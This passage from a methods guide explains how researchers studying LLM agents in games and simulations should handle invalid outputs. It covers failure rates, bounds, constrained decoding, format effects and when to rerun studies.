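- The failure rate itself. The high rate of empty replies from Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, is a sound finding about the model under that study's token limit, and useful to anyone planning to use it.
- Deployed performance, if the harness has the same limits, retries and fallback actions as the product.
- Valid-only results with the failure rates beside them, as a description of the valid outputs.
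- The bounds, even when they include zero.

The researcher could report the valid-only rates, failure rates and worst-case range for prompts A and B without claiming that prompt A increases cooperation.

### Match the checks to the strength of the claim

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier position paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), argues that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. It distinguishes exploratory work, claims about why something happens, and claims meant to guide policy. The last column below applies this scale to invalid outputs.

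| Claim | What Ye and colleagues require | Minimum checks for invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: this pattern deserves study | Modest evidence that the result does not come from a single prompt, random seed or model | Record who chose each action and report failure rates by condition |
| Mechanism: this is why the pattern occurs | Checks on the agents, memory, interaction, environment and measurement | Also try other handling rules, calculate bounds and run an agent that always fails |
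| Policy: this intervention will work | The broadest and strictest checks | Also repeat the study on several models with failures too rare to change the conclusion |

Exploratory work needs fewer checks, but it still needs some. Even as a tentative hypothesis, the first explanation of Kimi's results could have led other researchers to look for a strategy in a series of empty replies. Recording the source of each action would have prevented this with almost no extra work.

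The position paper also introduces TRAILS, a list of design choices to vary, which includes personas, memory, network structure and prompt format. The list has no entry for retries or fallback actions, and it leaves measurement to a later stage of evaluation. That makes sense when a parser only scores finished answers, but in a repeated game the rule for handling invalid replies determines what the other players see, so it belongs on the list. Otherwise, researchers could vary everything on the list without noticing that the parser was choosing moves for one of the models.

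The accompanying Social Simulation Audit Card is more directly useful. Before looking at the results, researchers write down the claim, the changes they will test, how far the result may shift before they abandon the claim, and how precise the estimate must be. Afterwards they label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. A conclusion that changes under another handling rule would be sensitive to implementation, and one whose bounds include zero would be inconclusive.

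Ye and colleagues' results show why the criterion has to be set first. They applied the card to a simulation in which 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a social network, to test whether the agents interact mostly with others who share their views. Several changes to the simulation altered the strength of this pattern. But the researchers had not specified how strong it had to be to count as an echo chamber, so their verdict was inconclusive. They acknowledge that their case studies were not preregistered audits.

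Audits also have sampling error. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. The later paper reports the reverse, also with 30 runs per condition. The two papers used different statistical tests, but their estimates also differ. So a single audit that finds no significant change is weak evidence that a design choice doesn't matter.

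A fair complaint about the worst-case bounds is that they are too pessimistic. They allow for a model that defects in every failed trial under one prompt and cooperates in every failed trial under the other, which is hard to believe. A researcher can assume instead that the cooperation rate in failed trials is within g points of the rate in valid ones. The all-valid difference then lies within this distance of the valid-only difference:

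largest shift = g × (f_A + f_B)

For prompts A and B, the failure rates add up to 0.30. If g is 20 points, the shift is at most 6 points, so the difference is between +4 and +16 points. The direction could reverse only if g were more than 33 points and the failed trials differed in opposite directions under the two prompts.

This is closer to the clearinghouse's approach, but the clearinghouse had data to support its assumptions. An agent researcher could get such data by regenerating a random sample of the failed replies with a higher token limit and comparing them with the valid ones. Without that evidence, a value of 20 is a guess, and the researcher should state the assumption in the same sentence as any claim that relies on it.

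The researcher might therefore set these rules in advance. If the worst-case range lies above zero after allowing for sampling error, they make the claim. If only the range for g = 20 does, they make the claim and state the assumption. If neither does, they report only the rates and bounds. Under these rules, the researcher would withhold the claim about prompts A and B, because with 200 trials per prompt, even the range for g = 20 falls partly below zero once sampling error is included.

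Cost is a more practical objection, since a large simulation can be expensive and researchers are reluctant to discard one. Ye and colleagues answer a similar complaint by letting researchers focus on the checks that matter most to their claim, provided they list the ones they omitted. Many of the checks for invalid outputs are cheap. Rescoring stored replies under another rule and calculating bounds require no new model calls, and an agent built to always fail costs nothing to run. Failures are expensive when they are discovered at the end, but a researcher who applies the screen after the first few runs can pause with most of the budget unspent.

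## Remove the cause and run the study again

A researcher who has withheld a claim can often fix whatever caused the failures and repeat the study. In the comparison of prompts A and B, 47 of the 50 invalid outputs under prompt B hit the token limit, so a higher limit would probably prevent most of them. But changing the harness can also change what the model chooses.

### Match the remedy to the cause

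| Cause | Remedy | Bias it may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reaches the token limit | Raise the limit | Longer reasoning may lead to different choices |
| The reply repeats itself endlessly | Change the sampling settings | Choices may become more or less varied |
| Illegal moves | List the legal actions in each prompt | The list may steer choices, and the player no longer needs to know the rules |
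| Misread answers | Repair the parser | The repair may cause new misreadings, perhaps mostly in one condition |
| A choice buried in free text | Use a separate extraction call | The extractor may change the answer |
| Refusals | Offer an explicit "decline" option | Models may decline where they would have chosen |
| Format errors | Simplify the format or block invalid tokens | Actions may become more or less likely |

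Raising the token limit can improve scores substantially when truncation is the cause of failures. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 hard competition maths problems and asked for a long JSON reply with a field for each stage of the solution. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 percent of replies were truncated and the model scored 52.5 percent. With 8,192 tokens, 2 percent were truncated and it scored 84.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini never reached either limit, and its score only rose from 34 to 36 percent.

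More tokens don't help a model that is stuck in a loop. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, asked seven small models to turn clinical notes into structured data. When their software found no structured object in a reply, the usual reason was that the model had repeated text endlessly. Researchers should therefore read a few truncated replies before allowing longer ones.

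Rewriting the prompt can reduce failures by changing the task. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B produced readable YAML (another text format for data) for 23.4 percent of notes when asked for any relevant medical information, and for 92.2 percent when asked for one category, such as medications, which is an easier task. Keeping the original question but requesting JSON instead of YAML raised the rate only to 59.8 percent, but it left the task unchanged.

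Requiring a particular output format can also eliminate refusals. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave five models questionnaires written for people, and none refused when the prompt asked for JSON. That is convenient for a study of personality scores but would spoil a study of which questions models refuse. Adding a "decline" option lets models refuse in a form the parser can read. If models decline much more often than they refused before the option was added, the option itself is probably causing the extra refusals.

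### How constrained decoding changes choices

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The decoding software sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws the next token from them. Every finished reply then follows the required format, but the constraint may change how often each action appears.

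Suppose a harness accepts only "Cooperate" or "Defect" as a complete reply. Without constraints, the model starts with "Cooperate" 40 percent of the time and always stops there. It starts with "Defect" 60 percent of the time, but stops there in only 10 percent of those cases. Otherwise it writes, "Defecting now would ruin the later rounds, so I cooperate."

| Reply | Sampling freely | Sampling freely, valid replies only | Constrained decoding |
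|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| "Defect" | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| "Defecting now would ruin…" | 54% | Discarded | Impossible |

Once the model has written "Defect", constrained decoding blocks "ing", so the reply has to end there. More than half of all replies would have been arguments against defecting, but they are recorded as defections.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, describe how to avoid this distortion. Their target is for valid replies to keep the relative probabilities the model gives them, which in the example means 87 and 13 percent. To reach it one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a valid reply:

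corrected probability of a token = P(token) × c(token) ÷ (the sum of P × c over all possible tokens)

Park and colleagues call c the "expected future grammaticality". In the example, c is 1 after "Cooperate" and 0.1 after "Defect", so the weights are 0.40 and 0.06, which normalize to the 87 and 13 percent. Ordinary constrained decoding treats c as 1 whenever at least one valid ending exists, however unlikely.

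Park and colleagues also found the effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it produced one about 90 percent of the time. They then used constrained decoding to allow only 00000 and five-digit strings that start with 1. Only 30 percent of the strings then ended in 1, because once the model started with 0, it could only produce 00000.

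Calculating c exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts as ordinary constrained decoding and improves its estimates of c as it collects samples. Retrying an unchanged prompt until the reply is valid reaches the same target exactly, but can take very many attempts.

Grammar-aligned decoding therefore has the same selection problem as retries, because it reproduces the rate among valid replies rather than the all-valid rate. In the example, the discarded replies favour cooperation, so the all-valid rate is 94 percent and the grammar-aligned figure of 87 percent is close. If those replies had instead read "Defect, because B betrayed me", the all-valid rate would be 40 percent, and ordinary constrained decoding would give exactly that rate. Researchers can tell which case they are in only by reading some unconstrained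 replies.

The distortion is probably smaller when the model reasons freely and the constraint applies only to the final line, because the reasoning has usually determined the action by then. Constrained decoding also forces a model to output an action when it would otherwise have refused.

### Whether required formats impair reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a set format. They tested five models, all now old, on maths, symbol puzzles and classification. On grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0 percent in free text and 49.3 percent when the prompt specified JSON fields for the reasoning and the answer. Only 0.13 percent of its JSON replies had parsing errors, too few to explain the drop.

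Claude 3 Haiku fell further, from 86.5 to 23.4 percent, but about 60 percent of its JSON replies on this test had parsing errors. Much of the drop may therefore have come from formatting rather than weaker reasoning. Classification results were mixed, and some improved under JSON. On one symbol puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

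In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on maths, science, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. For the six models with downloadable weights, accuracy changed significantly in 76 of 144 comparisons on the reasoning tests, and fell in 72 of those. Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format. Accuracy was 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the model was only asked for a format, and 55.7 percent when constrained decoding also enforced it. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 55.7 to 92.2 percent.

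The scores of three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, barely fell on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths when the decoder enforced XML, often writing a placeholder instead of the answer.

Fan found a large loss for the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two results are compatible once we account for the required reply length and the token limit.

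| Model and source | Required output | Change in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Lee and colleagues | Short JSON | +1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Fan | Short JSON | +4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Fan | Long JSON, 2,048 tokens | −36.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Fan | Long JSON, 8,192 tokens | −4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fan | Long JSON, 2,048 tokens | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Fan | Long JSON, 2,048 tokens | −28.0 |
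| GPT-4o-mini, Fan | Forced function call | −50 |

Many agent harnesses collect actions through a forced function call. GPT-4o-mini usually filled in the call without writing any reasoning first. Output format may also affect stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 percent on 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0 percent in JSON, although a gap that size could be chance (p = 0.09).

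Fan reports no parse failures among the generated replies, even though almost half of Haiku's long JSON replies were truncated. When the scoring code found no answer field, it took the last number in the text, so a truncated reply could still yield a number that counted as the answer. The code scored 45 of the 49 truncated replies as wrong.

Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Together, these studies suggest that a short format with plenty of room for reasoning does little to hurt the performance of recent commercial models. Long templates, tight limits and forced calls are much riskier, particularly for smaller models.

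Letting the model answer freely and then reformatting the answer in a second call recovers most of the accuracy lost by requiring a formatted reply. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. In several cases the reformatted answers scored higher than the free-text answers, by 8 points for one model on science questions. Either the second call changed some answers, or it made the scoring code able to read correct answers it had missed. In a study of behaviour, a changed answer would be a serious error, so the second call needs the same checks as any other extractor.

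### Whether required formats change choices

There is less evidence on choices, but it is more concerning because a game about cooperation has no correct answer that would reveal a shift.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) had models play economic games and found that switching from open-ended to multiple-choice answers significantly affected 55.0 percent of their decisions. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged whether one business model was better than another. It almost always answered "No" to a yes-or-no question, but leaned towards "Yes" when it answered on a five-point scale or gave a probability. Each format had only 20 samples. Another model, o4-mini, was more consistent.

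Menus of numbers have a similar effect. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) asked Qwen3-14B for values between 0 and 100. Offering only multiples of ten made the answers cluster around a few of them. A poker or bargaining study that lets the model choose amounts from a menu instead of freely might therefore remove illegal bets but create a preference for round numbers.

Format can also hide differences between models. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked for one-word answers in prose and in several data formats, without enforcing the formats. The models' answers became more alike under JSON and XML but not under YAML or CSV, so structure alone does not explain the effect.

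No general formula can correct for these effects, because even their direction is disputed. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study in which forced choices looked close to random once adjusted for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural differences grew stronger without fixed options. Researchers should instead give each model the same single decisions both with fixed options and as free-text questions, and have people read the free-text replies. If the choices differ, the claim should state the format, as in "A cooperates less than B when choosing from a menu".

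### Re-score stored replies or start again

Sometimes the stored data are enough. It depends on whether the text contains the choice and whether an error affected anything that came later.

| What went wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| The parser misread answers to separate questions, and the raw text is complete | Re-score every condition with the repaired parser |
| Replies to separate questions were empty or truncated | Collect new replies |
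| The parser misread a move and the other players saw the wrong one | Run the game again |
| The remedy changes the prompt, menu or format | Run everything again |

If the harness saved the complete state of a game, researchers can restart it just before the first wrong move. This works only if the same model version is still available.

A small repair to a web agent shows how much stored outputs can establish. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) presents an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to find information on live websites. The model's replies sometimes included stray control markers of the kind that separate turns in a chat. The harness typed them into search boxes, and the sites returned nothing. Because each reply became part of the next prompt, the model kept repeating the markers.

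This happened in 15 of 305 task attempts. The agent succeeded in 7.7 percent of the affected attempts that Han could score and 41.7 percent of the others. The markers may have appeared more often in difficult tasks, so this gap does not measure the harm they did. Even if the repair made the affected attempts succeed as often as the rest, overall success would rise by only about 1.7 points.

Han tested the repair by applying it to all 7,705 recorded steps. It changed all 551 steps that contained stray markers and none of the other 7,154. This is a good test of whether a repair damages valid replies, and it needs no model calls. But, as with Gemma's misread moves in hide-and-seek, it can't show how the attempts would have ended with the repair in place. The official scores don't isolate the repair's effect either. The agent's score rose from 41 to 46 out of 100 in the submission that introduced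 the repair, but that submission also included several other changes.

### Run every condition again

The rerun should include every condition, not just the one that failed, because the new settings may also affect replies that were already valid. If prompt B gets a higher token limit and prompt A doesn't, a difference between them could come from the limit. Rerunning only the failed trials is worse, because it resamples those trials but not the rest.

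Commercial models can also change between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 percent with Fan's long JSON template, then 60 and 63 percent when Fan repeated the test later, while its scores under the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's systems but has no direct evidence of one. The drop therefore also casts some doubt on the finding that the template doesn't affect Sonnet. A researcher who compared the later JSON runs with the earlier free-text runs would have found a large format effect that the original experiment didn't show.

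Earlier findings about a harness can also stop being true. Han first found that allowing the agent more steps made no difference. After other repairs, raising the limit from 40 to 80 steps increased the number of solved tasks from at most one of eight to four of eight.

### Identical settings or settings fitted to each model

A study that compares prompts for one model should keep all other settings identical, but identical settings can be unfair when a study compares models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 94 tokens and Claude Haiku 4.5 used 665 on 77 maths problems that both solved in free text. With the long JSON template, the same 2,048-token limit truncated 5 percent of Sonnet's replies and 49 percent of Haiku's.

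For a claim about dispositions or reasoning, it is fairer to set each model's reply-length limit by the same rule than to give every model the same limit. For example, each model's limit could be raised until fewer than 1 percent of its pilot replies reach it. If the question is which model does better on a fixed budget, identical limits are right.

Prompts may need adjusting too. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly 38 percent of task failures in deployed agents to parsing problems. When they rewrote the prompts of IBM's CUGA agent to address the failures they found, mid-sized models such as Llama 4 and Mistral Medium improved notably, and the agent kept its benchmark results. The original prompts had evidently made those models look weaker than they were.

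The same fix can help one model more than another. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that well-matched constraints improved the code of Gemma-2-2B more than that of the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. Such a gain applies to a deployed system only if that system uses the same constraints.

Fitting settings to each model lets researchers favour one, deliberately or not. Researchers should allow the same number of pilot attempts for each model, choose settings by failure rate alone and fix them before the main runs. Fitting the wording is riskier than fitting the token limit, since different wording can change a model's choices. If the wording has to differ, researchers should run every model with every version.

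### When to lift the block

A researcher can make the withheld claim once four conditions hold:

1. Fresh runs show that the cause is gone. A lower failure rate is not enough, because a parser that guesses or a decoder that prevents refusals will also lower it. For truncation, the stop reasons should show that replies now finish. For a parser repair, people should check a new sample of raw text.
2. The researcher repeats the failure table for every condition. A remedy may replace one kind of failure with another, or move the failures to a different condition.
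3. The result is stable under the handling rules and limits fixed before the new runs.
4. The paper discloses the earlier result, what went wrong, what changed and how many other remedies the researcher tried. Otherwise, someone could keep adjusting the harness until the preferred answer appeared.

For prompts A and B, suppose the researcher raises the token limit under both and collects 1,000 new trials for each.

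| | Original runs | Fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per prompt | 200 | 1,000 |
| Invalid outputs, A and B | 5.0% and 25.0% | 0.6% and 1.0% |
| Cooperation among valid outputs, A and B | 70.0% and 60.0% | 70.0% and 62.0% |
| Difference among valid outputs | +10.0 points | +8.0 points |
| Worst-case range | −3.5 to +26.5 | +7.2 to +8.8 |
| Range with sampling error | −11.2 to +34.3 | +3.7 to +12.3 |

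Counting every invalid output as a defection now gives a difference of 8.2 points, and counting every one as cooperation gives 7.8. The whole range lies above zero even with sampling error, so the researcher can claim that the model cooperates more under prompt A at the new token limit. Claiming that it cooperates at least 5 points more would still require more trials.
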